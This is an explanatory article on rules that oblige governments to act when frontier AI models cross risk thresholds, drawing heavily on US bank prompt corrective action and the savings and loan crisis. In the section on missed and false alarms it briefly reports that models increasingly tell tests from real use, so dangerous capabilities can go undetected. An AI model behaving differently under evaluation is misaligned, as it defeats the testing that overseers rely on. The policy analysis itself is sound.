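# Predefined Triggers for State Intervention in Frontier AI Development

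## What is a predefined trigger for state intervention?

A predefined trigger for state intervention is a rule, fixed in advance, that links a measured event to a government action and sets a deadline for that action. American banking law has had one since 1991, when Congress tied bank regulators' duties to the capital of the banks they oversee, after the savings and loan crisis. Drug regulators have a looser tool, the clinical hold, which keeps a trial from starting or stops one under way. More recently, people have asked whether something similar could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

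All of these arrangements address the same problem. A regulator sees worrying but inconclusive signs that a company is heading for serious harm, and must decide whether to act now or wait. Acting now has visible consequences, such as a bank closing or a product leaving the market. Waiting has no such consequences today, and better evidence may turn up next month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma": capabilities grow fast while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, and late action may leave society exposed. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), suggested that the dilemma may be reduced by early-warning systems, some of which set off particular measures when new evidence of risk appears. A predefined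 trigger puts that idea into law and applies it to the government's own actions.

### Why an honest regulator waits

Officials may delay even when they are neither corrupt nor lazy. Econlib's *Asymmetric Accountability*, an essay on officials' incentives, starts from the observation that people guard hardest against the mistakes that could get them fired. An official is more likely to be fired for a mistake with identifiable victims and a record of who made it than for one whose harm is spread thinly over many people, appears much later, and can't be traced to a single decision.

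In the essay's main example, the bias is towards caution. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who approves a harmful drug faces headlines and hearings, while patients who die waiting for a good drug are rarely counted. So the direction of the bias seems to depend on the law's default. Officials are blamed for departing from it, whether by approving a product that needs permission or by stopping a business that doesn't. Bank supervisors mostly face the second kind of blame, as does any government that lets companies train and release AI models without a licence.

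*Early intervention regimes for weak banks* (Svoronos, 2018), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists reasons why supervisors hold back. Forceful measures may push a weak bank into failure, or amount to an admission that policy has failed. Supervisors are also tempted to wait until the bank's decline can serve as proof, by which time much of the damage has happened. *The quest for supervisory effectiveness* (Hernández de Cos, 2026), a speech by the head of the BIS, cites worry about legal challenges as one reason why supervisors still prefer informal persuasion to formal orders. Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010), in *The Making of Good Supervision*, distinguish the "ability" to supervise from the "will" to act, and think the will is particularly hard to build.

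The technical term for such waiting is forbearance, a regulator's choice not to act, or to act later or more mildly, despite having grounds to act. Forbearance is not always wrong. Restoy (2017) warns in *Early intervention regimes* that premature action can hasten a bank's failure, and that studies of failed banks leave out the weak banks that recovered under quiet pressure.

### Rules against discretion

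Timid officials are not the only reason to bind policymakers to a rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that knows the facts, shares the public's goals and picks the best action at every moment can still end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would rather have no houses there, but once houses are built, it makes sense to pay for dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees. People would have built elsewhere if they had believed that no levees would come. Announcing a plan to build no levees fails because everybody knows the government will have good reasons to abandon it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out.

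The formal argument needs only two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, private actors make decisions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. The decision x₁ depends partly on the π₂ that people expect. By the second period, x₁ has already been decided, so a government choosing afresh picks the π₂ that maximises S with x₁ held fixed, ignoring how expectations of π₂ influenced x₁. Its choice matches the best overall plan only if those expectations had no effect on x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government is not being short-sighted, since it weighs the whole future at each step.

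Bank closures follow the same pattern. *Too Many to Fail*, a theoretical paper on closure policy, models a regulator who lets surviving banks buy failed ones when few fail, but finds a rescue best when many fail together. This gives banks a reason to take the same risks as other banks. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* likewise treats time inconsistency as a more fundamental source of leniency than regulators' poor incentives.

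Applied to AI, the argument would be that a developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards considers what the government will do if the finished model turns out to be dangerous when customers already depend on it. If the likely answer is a long negotiation, the developer has less reason to spend on safeguards now. This analogy holds only to the extent that developers plan around expected enforcement.

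Writing a rule down does not make it binding. Money and Banking's introduction, *Time Consistency*, argues that in a crisis legislators will repeal laws that forbid bank bailouts, because the alternative looks like economic collapse. A trigger is likewise not binding if it requires something a government cannot bear to do.

Discretion can also be defended on its merits. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005) models a regulator facing problem banks whose collateral may lose its value. In the model, leniency is the best policy when a collapse in that value is sufficiently unlikely, and prompt closure is best when it is sufficiently likely. Restoy objects that rigid rules put officials in a "straitjacket". Hernández de Cos argues that rules alone are unlikely to catch the main risks in time, citing the March 2023 failures of banks that had met their capital requirements. In practice,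 the choice between rules and discretion is a matter of degree. Svoronos compared six formal regimes for weak banks and found that none was entirely automatic.

### The seven parts of a trigger

The labels "rules" and "discretion" are too coarse for drafting a law, so it helps to break a trigger into its parts. In a hypothetical example, a private company owns an old dam above a town. Some water always seeps through, but a sharp rise in seepage may mean that the dam is weakening. The legislature adopts the following rule.

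| Part | What it settles | The dam rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity or event to watch | Water seeping through the dam |
| Threshold | The value at which the trigger fires | 50 litres per second |
| Verifier | Who establishes the value | An engineer whom the state pays and the owner cannot dismiss |
| Duty or permission | Whether the regulator must act or may act | The inspector must order the owner to lower the reservoir by four metres |
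| Deadline | The time allowed for acting | 72 hours from the engineer's reading |
| Default outcome | What happens by law if the regulator does nothing | The owner's right to hold water above the lower level lapses |
| Exit condition | What ends the restriction | Seepage below 30 litres per second for 30 days |

Suppose the engineer measures seepage at 55 on a Monday morning. The inspector has until Thursday morning to order the lower limit. If the inspector issues no order by then, the limit takes effect anyway. Once the owner has repaired the dam and seepage has stayed at 28 for a month, the owner may refill the reservoir. The gap between 50 and 30 keeps the restriction from switching on and off with every small change in the reading.

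Changing even one part of the trigger can bring back delay. If the owner takes the readings, the party with the most to lose controls the indicator. Svoronos notes that weak banks have the strongest reasons to inflate their reported solvency. If "must" becomes "may", the inspector faces the original choice again. Real laws differ on whether action is mandatory. An American bank regulator must impose specified measures once a bank falls below certain capital levels, whereas under the European Union's 2014 regime the supervisor only has to investigate, decide explicitly whether to intervene, and document the decision.

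The default outcome matters most when the regulator fails in its duty. Without it, an inspector who fails to act may be breaking the law, but the reservoir stays full. The exit condition protects the owner. An owner who cannot tell what would end a restriction has a strong reason to challenge the first order in court, and an official who can prolong a restriction at will has a power the legislature may not have meant to give. A firm duty can also help regulators because, as Svoronos observes, it shields them from litigation and from pressure to delay.

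### Coverage, company promises and the duty of the state

Many of the thresholds already in AI law only determine who must follow it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discuss these as a way of scoping, in which a figure for computing power or number of users determines which developers must disclose information, undergo outside assessment or report incidents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the two best-known figures. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) pose systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ before it was revoked in January 2025.

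Crossing such a coverage threshold leads to reports and tests, whereas crossing an intervention threshold leads to a restriction. Crude proxies are easier to defend for coverage because a threshold set too low only burdens a harmless developer with paperwork, while an intervention threshold set too low stops a harmless model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that computing power offers quantitative precision, but warns against tying a rule to one particular way of using it. The same indicator can still serve either purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a regime in which thresholds of training computation would underpin a prohibition.

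A company's if-then commitment comes closer to a trigger. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's main example, the "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Because nobody can safely test for the tripwire itself, the commitment can take effect earlier, when easier tests suggest that the model is getting near it. People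 who disagree about when or whether such a capability will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does.

In the voluntary version, the company chooses the indicator, runs the test and judges the result, and it can choose how much to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Amazon's framework rules out deploying a model past a critical threshold without adequate safeguards, but does not commit the company to pausing development. A legislature could turn such promises into legal duties of the company, and the Carnegie primer allows for enforcement by regulators. A trigger for state intervention goes further by binding the government, requiring an official to act by a certain date whatever the company has promised.

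### Why development, and not only release

Amazon's omission matters because a model can be dangerous before any customer sees it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after deploying it. Someone who steals the weights can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so the Carnegie primer would have some developers not even store a model past the tripwire. The company may also use the model internally, and the review of Amazon's framework found it unclear whether "deployment" in the framework covers such use.

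Control also gets harder once a dangerous model exists. Under the regime in *The Closing Window*, governments could let existing systems run freely because these systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems appeared, governments would also have to monitor the running of models, down to small clusters of chips capable of running them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that waiting for "enough" evidence can impair policymakers' ability to act at all.

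A decision to halt development rests on a forecast of what the unfinished model would do. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so an unnecessary halt is hard to recognise even afterwards. The forecasts are also unreliable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) see no stable scientific consensus in the field.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

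A trigger can fail to fire when intervention is needed (a missed alarm) or fire when it is not (a false alarm). The statistical labels "Type I" and "Type II" are less convenient because their meanings swap depending on the hypothesis being tested. For example, Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* uses "Type I" for the approval of a bad product, which here would be a missed alarm.

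How often each error happens depends on the quality of the test and also on how rare the danger is. Take 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and a test that gives the right answer four times out of five for dangerous and harmless models alike. (All the numbers are invented.) The test flags 4 of the 5 dangerous models. It also flags one in five of the 95 harmless ones, which makes 19. Of the 23 alarms, 19 are false. If p is the share of dangerous models, s the chance that the test flags a dangerous one and f the chance that it flags a harmless one, then the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

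p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) ≈ 17%.

If 50 out of 100 models were dangerous, 80% of the same test's alarms would be correct. Its alarms are less reliable when dangerous models are rare, because even a modest error rate among the many harmless models produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other.

| Threshold | Dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
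|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 0 | 38 | 88% |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | 19 | 83% |
| High | 2 | 3 | 5 | 71% |

Most alarms are false in every row, but that alone does not make the trigger a bad one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more dangerous model and adds 19 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed alarm does more than 19 times the damage of a false one. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches two more and adds 14 false alarms, so a missed alarm need only do more than seven times the damage. If a missed alarm means mass casualties and a false one means three weeks' delay, the low threshold is clearly better. The case for it is weaker if a false alarm can ruin a company or give an official a way to target one.

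A second, independent test of the same quality, run on the 23 flagged models, would leave an average of 3.2 dangerous and 3.8 harmless ones flagged, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be true. But the average number of dangerous models missed would rise from 1 to 1.8, and two similar tests will probably err on the same models, which reduces the benefit. This is a reason to attach mild consequences to the first alarm and severe ones only to the second. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends something similar for a government-led AI project, with a wide gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause.

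Real error rates will vary, unlike those in the table. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Counting flagged models will not reveal these missed alarms. Error rates also depend on the companies' own testing. In Carpenter and Ting's model, where the firm experiments before it seeks approval, a short testing period makes wrongful approvals more likely for large firms and concentrates wrongful rejections among small ones, while a long period reverses the pattern. Whoever sets the threshold has to accept some mixture of these errors. *Act early or pay later* (Balan, Restoy and Zamil, 2025) asks bank supervisors to tolerate a degree of failure when their judgement proves wrong. With a predefined trigger, legislators must decide how much of each error to accept before they know which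 company the rule will affect.

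## How did bank regulators lose their discretion to wait?

In December 1991 Congress passed a law specifying when American bank regulators must act against a failing bank, what they must do and how soon. The regulators had not asked for this. During the 1980s, regulators of banks and savings institutions had often let failing firms keep operating, and Congress had often encouraged them to do so.

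### Insolvent and open

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in deposits and lent the money as home mortgages. Their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, also ran the insurance fund that repaid depositors when a thrift failed. When interest rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more while their old fixed-rate mortgages still earned little. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures ordinary banks, counts 415 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982 in its history *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, once intangible assets such as goodwill are excluded. These thrifts held $220 billion, about a third of the industry's assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion.

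The Bank Board could not pay for closures, so it made its tests easier to pass. It lowered a thrift's minimum capital from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980, and to 3% in January 1982. New thrifts had twenty years to reach that minimum, so an owner who put up $2 million could have a thrift with $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. Congress passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that loosened capital requirements further and let thrifts make riskier loans. The 1980 law also raised the limit on deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account.

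The Board also changed how thrifts counted their capital. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over an insolvent one that owes depositors $100,000 and owns a $100,000 mortgage worth only $80,000 at current interest rates. The buyer records the $20,000 shortfall as goodwill, an asset that counts towards capital. From July 1982 the buyer could write off this goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year. It could also book the mortgage's return to full value as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Taking over the insolvent thrift therefore added $1,500 a year to the buyer's reported profits for about a decade. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital.

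These changes restricted the Board itself, because it could take enforcement action only on the basis of official capital. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts with $14.8 billion in assets were insolvent under the Board's own accounting rules, while 695 thrifts with $360 billion in assets were insolvent by tangible capital.

Regulators had some respectable reasons to wait. Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell. Rates did fall, and in 1983 many thrifts returned to profit. The FDIC also allowed some forbearance for the mutual savings banks it insured, at far lower cost, but it had the money to close the worst cases and it controlled the others tightly. The Bank Board could afford few closures, and it let insolvent thrifts grow. Thrift assets rose by 56% between 1982 and 1985, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks.

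The Board also had few people to restrain thrifts. In 1984 its examiners earned about $24,800 on average, while those at the three banking agencies earned between $30,800 and $37,900. It generally had five enforcement lawyers, who pursued only the strongest cases and compromised on the terms. The supervisors who could act on an examiner's findings worked for regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on closures and pressed the agencies to cut examination staff. When the Board tried to crack down on fast-growing thrifts from 1984, it met bitter opposition from the industry, the administration and key members of Congress, some of whom had come to see the regulators as "Gestapo-like".

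Lincoln Savings, in California, became the best-known case. Charles Keating, a property developer, bought it in 1984 and moved its money out of home loans and into land, shares and junk bonds. In April 1987 five senators met the Board's San Francisco examiners to ask about their long inquiry into Lincoln. Keating and his associates had given about $1.3 million to the senators' campaigns and causes, and the press later called them the "Keating Five". The San Francisco office recommended a takeover that spring, but the Board, under a new chairman, moved the case to Washington and did not seize Lincoln until April 1989. The failure cost the government roughly $3 billion. The Senate's ethics committee reprimanded one of the five, Alan Cranston, and criticised the others in varying degrees. It is hard to establish how much of the two-year delay the senators caused, since the Board had its own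 reasons to avoid an expensive closure.

The Heritage Foundation's *The S&L Debacle*, a critic's account, describes the early errors as honest but says campaign contributions increasingly caused those after 1985. Its worst example is the 1987 law meant to refill the insurance fund, which was insolvent by then. The law let the fund borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any year. The FDIC's history calls the sum "clearly inadequate".

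### Why an insolvent bank gambles

Insolvent thrifts that stayed open did further damage because their owners had good reason to make risky investments. Suppose a thrift owes insured depositors $100 million and has $96 million in assets. It can put $20 million of those assets into a building project that is equally likely to return $30 million or $2 million. The project returns $16 million on average, so it is a bad investment. The table compares this thrift with a healthy one that has the same deposits and $120 million in assets.

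| $ million | No gamble | Project succeeds | Project fails | Average if it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvent thrift: owners get | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Insolvent thrift: insurer loses | 4 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Healthy thrift: owners get | 20 | 30 | 2 | 16 |
| Healthy thrift: insurer loses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The healthy thrift's owners turn the project down because they would bear the loss themselves. The insolvent thrift's owners have no equity left to lose, so they take it, a choice economists call gambling for resurrection. They gain $3 million on average, while the insurer's expected loss rises from $4 million to $11 million.

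A thrift's owners are tempted to gamble before it becomes insolvent. If a thrift in this example has capital of c, and c is less than 18, the gamble leaves its owners with either c + 10 or nothing, an average of (c + 10)/2. That is more than c whenever c is below 10. A regulator who waits until capital reaches zero therefore intervenes only after the owners' interests have begun to conflict with the insurer's. This is the main argument for setting the intervention threshold well above insolvency.

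Lenders to a shaky firm would normally stop such a gamble by withdrawing their money. Insured depositors had no reason to do so, and thrifts that wanted more money to gamble with offered higher interest. Empire Savings, in Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984. According to the FDIC, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts in Texas had to pay at least half a percentage point more in interest to keep their depositors.

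### The bill

Congress abolished the Bank Board and its insurance fund in 1989 and began paying for closures with public money. In the most careful tally, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), the FDIC economists Curry and Shibut put the cost of the 1,043 thrift failures between 1986 and 1995 at $152.9 billion, of which the public paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest. Some estimates at the time were much higher, up to $500 billion, often because they added decades of interest on the money borrowed for the clean-up. Curry and Shibut reject this as double counting, because a house bought for $100,000 with a mortgage still costs $100,000, however much interest the buyer pays.

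The FDIC's history concludes that the government could have avoided much of the cost if it had faced its obligation to depositors in the early 1980s. Subtracting the $25 billion that closures would have cost in early 1983 from the later bill would overstate the cost of waiting, because the later bill includes thrifts that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist, and losses from a property slump that prompt closures would not have entirely prevented. The $25 billion is also a rough figure, which assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10%.

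### Seventy-two banks

The regulators of ordinary banks waited too, although they had better-paid staff and, for most of the decade, a solvent insurer. A weak agency and an empty fund therefore don't fully explain the delay. The evidence comes from *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's auditors drew a random sample of 72 banks, in three parts of the country, that were having trouble meeting minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. The three federal regulators were each responsible for 24 of these banks: the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks.

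The GAO judged that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases. These banks had known underlying problems that remained uncorrected, or had repeatedly broken banking rules or ignored earlier enforcement actions. Regulators had taken the strongest action available against 15 of the 22 banks in the sample that went on to repair both their capital and the cause of its decline. They had held back with 14 of the 20 banks that repaired neither.

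The association was statistically significant, but it does not prove that forceful action made the banks recover. Regulators may have pressed harder where they thought a bank could be saved. The sample also included only banks already short of capital, so it left out any that quiet persuasion had fixed earlier. The GAO's findings on timing are less open to these doubts. More than a year before the sampling date, examiners had recorded serious problems with earnings at 71% of the banks, with assets at 61% and with management at 47%. Regulators therefore knew about the problems but mostly did not act on them until capital fell.

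Regulators said they delayed enforcement orders because an order might scare off investors who could put new capital into the bank, and because they preferred to work with cooperative managers. The OCC had deliberately adopted this approach in the mid-1980s. In a number of cases, the new capital never arrived.

The GAO proposed four "tripwires", each bringing harsher responses than the last: poor internal controls, serious loan or earnings problems, capital below the minimum, and exhausted capital. Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, applied this system to a large bank whose failure was expected to cost the FDIC $2.7 billion. According to his testimony to Congress, *Bank Supervision* (Bowsher, 1991), the first tripwire would have been triggered by 1978 and the second by mid-1982. Examiners had instead reported the early problems to the bank's managers and taken no enforcement action. They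 made an informal agreement with the managers once the loans had seriously deteriorated, but introduced nothing stricter even when the bank kept paying dividends after its capital fell below the minimum.

Applying a rule to a bank already known to have failed makes the rule look good, because the exercise cannot show how many sound banks the first two tripwires would also have caught. All three regulators agreed that they should look beyond capital, but they doubted that anyone could quantify the quality of a bank's management, and they wanted to keep their discretion to judge each case. The GAO replied that officials could still waive a prescribed action if they justified and documented the waiver.

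The academic economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed a similar scheme, "structured early intervention and resolution," in 1988. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of academic critics of banking policy that Kaufman helped to lead, took it up. Regulators would be allowed to act when a bank's capital fell below the higher of several thresholds, required to act when it fell below the lower ones, and required to close the bank while its capital was still positive. If the closure came early enough, the owners would bear the whole loss and the deposit insurer none. Benston and Kaufman wanted to measure capital at market values and set the thresholds higher than those now in force.

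In September 1991 GAO officials told Congress that the reform bills in both houses basically incorporated the tripwire approach. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act became law on 19 December 1991. It put the capital thresholds into a new section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, under the name prompt corrective action (PCA), and they took effect a year later. Tripwires for everything other than capital went into section 39, which turned out to be much weaker.

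### The five categories

Section 38 sorts banks by their capital ratios. Three of the ratios in force in 2026 divide capital by risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond counts for little or nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full. These three differ in what counts as capital. The strictest definition, common equity tier 1, consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds certain preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt. A fourth ratio, the leverage ratio, divides tier 1 capital by unweighted average total assets.

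| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

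A bank must pass every test to belong in either of the top two categories. Regulators have tightened the requirements since the early years. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) lists tier 1 thresholds of 6%, 4% and 3%, and no separate test for common equity, which regulators added in 2015.

Congress fixed very few of these figures. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1831o*, lets the agencies set the levels by regulation and limits only the closure threshold. That threshold must be at least 2% of total assets and, above that floor, no more than 65% of the minimum leverage ratio. With that minimum at 4%, the agencies could choose anything from 2% to 2.6%, and they chose 2%. A regulator that wanted to repeat the early 1980s could therefore still lower the upper thresholds, but it could not lower the closure threshold without new legislation.

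### One bank, four losses

An invented bank shows how the duties build up. It has $1,000 million in assets, mostly home mortgages and government bonds, and owes depositors $930 million. The remaining $70 million is capital, all common equity. Because its assets carry low risk weights, the leverage ratio determines its category until the very end. The bank then suffers a series of losses on its mortgages.

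| Losses so far ($m) | Assets ($m) | Capital ($m) | Capital / assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | Well capitalised |
| 25 | 975 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| 35 | 965 | 35 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| 45 | 955 | 25 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 55 | 945 | 15 | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised |

After the first loss of $25 million, the regulator has no new duty. The bank may not pay a dividend, or a management fee to a controlling owner, that would leave it undercapitalised, so it can pay out about $6 million at most. If the regulator finds, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that the bank is in an unsafe condition or engaged in an unsafe practice, it may also impose some of the restrictions meant for undercapitalised banks. On the same grounds, it can treat a well-capitalised or undercapitalised bank as if it were one category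 lower, but it can never move a bank into the critical category this way.

Another $10 million of losses takes the ratio below 4%. The regulator must then monitor the bank closely, and the bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital. The bank generally has 45 days to submit the plan, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. The regulator may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic, it is likely to succeed, and any company that controls the bank guarantees compliance, with liability of up to 5% of the bank's assets (here about $48 million). Until the regulator accepts a plan, the bank may not let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next. The bank also needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. As the GAO noted in 2007, these restrictions are automatic, so they bind the bank even if no official acts.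 The regulator may add any of the harsher measures from the next stage if it finds them necessary.

At 2.6% the regulator must choose at least one measure from a list of ten. It can, for example, make the bank sell new shares, shrink, give up a risky activity or dismiss directors and senior managers. Three of the measures are mandatory unless the regulator determines that they would not help: forcing the bank to raise capital or merge, restricting its dealings with affiliated companies, and capping the interest it pays on deposits. The cap is meant to prevent the kind of bidding for deposits that had kept insolvent Texas thrifts open. The bank also needs the regulator's written approval to give senior executives a bonus or pay rise. The same rules apply to an undercapitalised bank with a higher ratio if it fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out. The regulator still has some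 discretion, because the tenth item on the list is any other action that it thinks would work better.

The last $10 million leaves the bank with $945 million in assets against $930 million in deposits. It is still solvent on paper, but the regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes the bank over and sells or liquidates it, or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator, who runs it temporarily. In the meantime the bank needs the FDIC's permission for any unusual transaction, and after 60 days it must stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt (debt repaid only after its other creditors). Regulators close a solvent bank because its assets may be worth less than its books show. If the assets sell for only $900 million, the bank's remaining capital covers a third of the $45 million shortfall, and uninsured depositors and the insurer bear the other $30 million. How often books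 overstate assets in this way is a question about capital ratios in general, which a later section discusses.

The law allows two exceptions to the 90-day rule. First, the regulator may take some other action if it documents why this would better limit the insurer's long-term losses and the FDIC agrees. That decision lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one, and renewals can delay receivership for only about a year. If a bank became critically undercapitalised on 1 January, for example, and is still in that state on average from October to December, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The second exception lets the regulator wait longer if the bank has positive net worth, profits or a sustainable upward trend in earnings, a falling share of bad loans, and a record of substantial compliance with its plan. The heads of both the regulator and the FDIC must also certify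 that the bank is "viable and not expected to fail".

Compared with the dam rule in the previous section, PCA has a clear indicator and firm deadlines, but only some of its consequences are automatic. The limits on dividends and growth take effect without a decision by the regulator, but a bank closes only when somebody signs an order. A regulator that lets the deadline pass breaks the law, yet the bank stays open. The indicator also depends on the bank's own quarterly financial reports, which examiners check during their visits, so a loss that nobody has recognised does not trigger a deadline.

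The statute gives banks and their managers some protection. The agencies must put their determinations in writing. A director or executive whom the regulator forces out can petition for reinstatement within 10 days. The hearing must normally take place within 30 days of the petition, and the decision must come within 60 days of the hearing. The dismissed person must prove that staying on would materially strengthen the bank's recovery. Section 38 sets only a minimum and leaves all the regulators' other powers intact, so they may act earlier than PCA requires.

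### The review after a costly failure

Congress also required reviews of the regulators themselves. When a bank failure causes the insurance fund a "material loss", the inspector general of the responsible agency, its internal watchdog, must report within six months on why the bank's problems led to the loss, how the agency supervised the bank and whether it applied section 38 properly. The report must recommend ways to prevent similar losses, and it goes to the GAO and, on request, to any member of Congress. The agency must also give it to any member of the public who asks, and cannot withhold parts of it under the usual exemption for internal deliberations.

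The original test for a material loss was $25 million or 2% of the bank's assets, whichever was greater. According to Counsel Stack's *Prompt corrective action*, Congress replaced this test in 2010, while many banks were failing. The new threshold was initially $200 million and has been $50 million since 2014. For smaller losses, the inspector general only has to check whether anything unusual warrants a full review.

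The reviews weaken the incentive to wait because they put decisions not to act on the record. Officials know in advance that someone who wasn't involved in the case will reconstruct what the examiners saw and when. But a review starts only when the fund has lost money, so a regulator who waited and was lucky doesn't face one, and neither does a regulator who restricted a bank that would have recovered on its own. If the reviews change behaviour at all, they should lead regulators to act earlier, with no matching pressure to avoid false alarms.

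### Section 39, the half that gave way

Section 39 was supposed to provide the tripwires the GAO had wanted, which would trigger action before a bank's capital fell. The 1991 version required regulators to issue binding standards for a bank's operations and management, executive pay, asset quality, earnings and stock valuation, with numerical standards for assets and earnings. Banks complained of the burden. In 1994, as the GAO's 2007 report recounts, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards and allowed the agencies to issue guidelines instead of regulations, which they did.

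The remaining procedure has two steps. If a bank fails to meet a standard, the regulator may ask for a plan to correct the problem. If the bank then fails to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulator must issue a public order. The regulator can therefore avoid this duty by not asking for a plan. When a standard has no numerical threshold, the regulator also decides whether the bank has failed to meet it.

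The regulators' 1991 objection had some force, since a number for the quality of management would be hard to defend in court. But the numerical standards that Congress dropped were for assets and earnings, which are far easier to measure. Congress thus kept a firm rule for capital, which the GAO had called a "valid, but lagging" indicator, and gave regulators broad discretion over the indicators that had given earlier warning in the GAO's sample.

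### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress has not amended section 38 since 2010, but the agencies have recently changed several rules around it, including one for the largest banks. Until 2026, the banking subsidiaries of the biggest American groups had to meet a supplementary leverage ratio of 6% to count as well capitalised. The OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025) announced a rule, effective from April 2026, that cuts this standard to between 3% and 4% and removes it from the PCA categories. A bank that falls short now faces growing limits on dividends and bonuses instead of losing its "well capitalised" label. The agencies argued that the old standard had discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as government bonds, because a leverage ratio treats safe and risky assets alike.

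Small banks also got relief. A bank with less than $10 billion in assets that meets certain other conditions can opt into a simpler regime, which treats it as well capitalised for PCA if it meets a single leverage ratio. OCC's *Community Bank Leverage Ratio* (2026) describes a rule that lowers the required ratio from above 9% to above 8%. A bank that falls below this level has four quarters to recover, up from two, as long as its ratio stays above 7%. The change took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC Finalize Revisions* (2026). The invented bank above, with its 7% ratio, would not have qualified for the simpler regime even before its losses. Both rules change which banks count as well capitalised, but not the thresholds for mandatory action.

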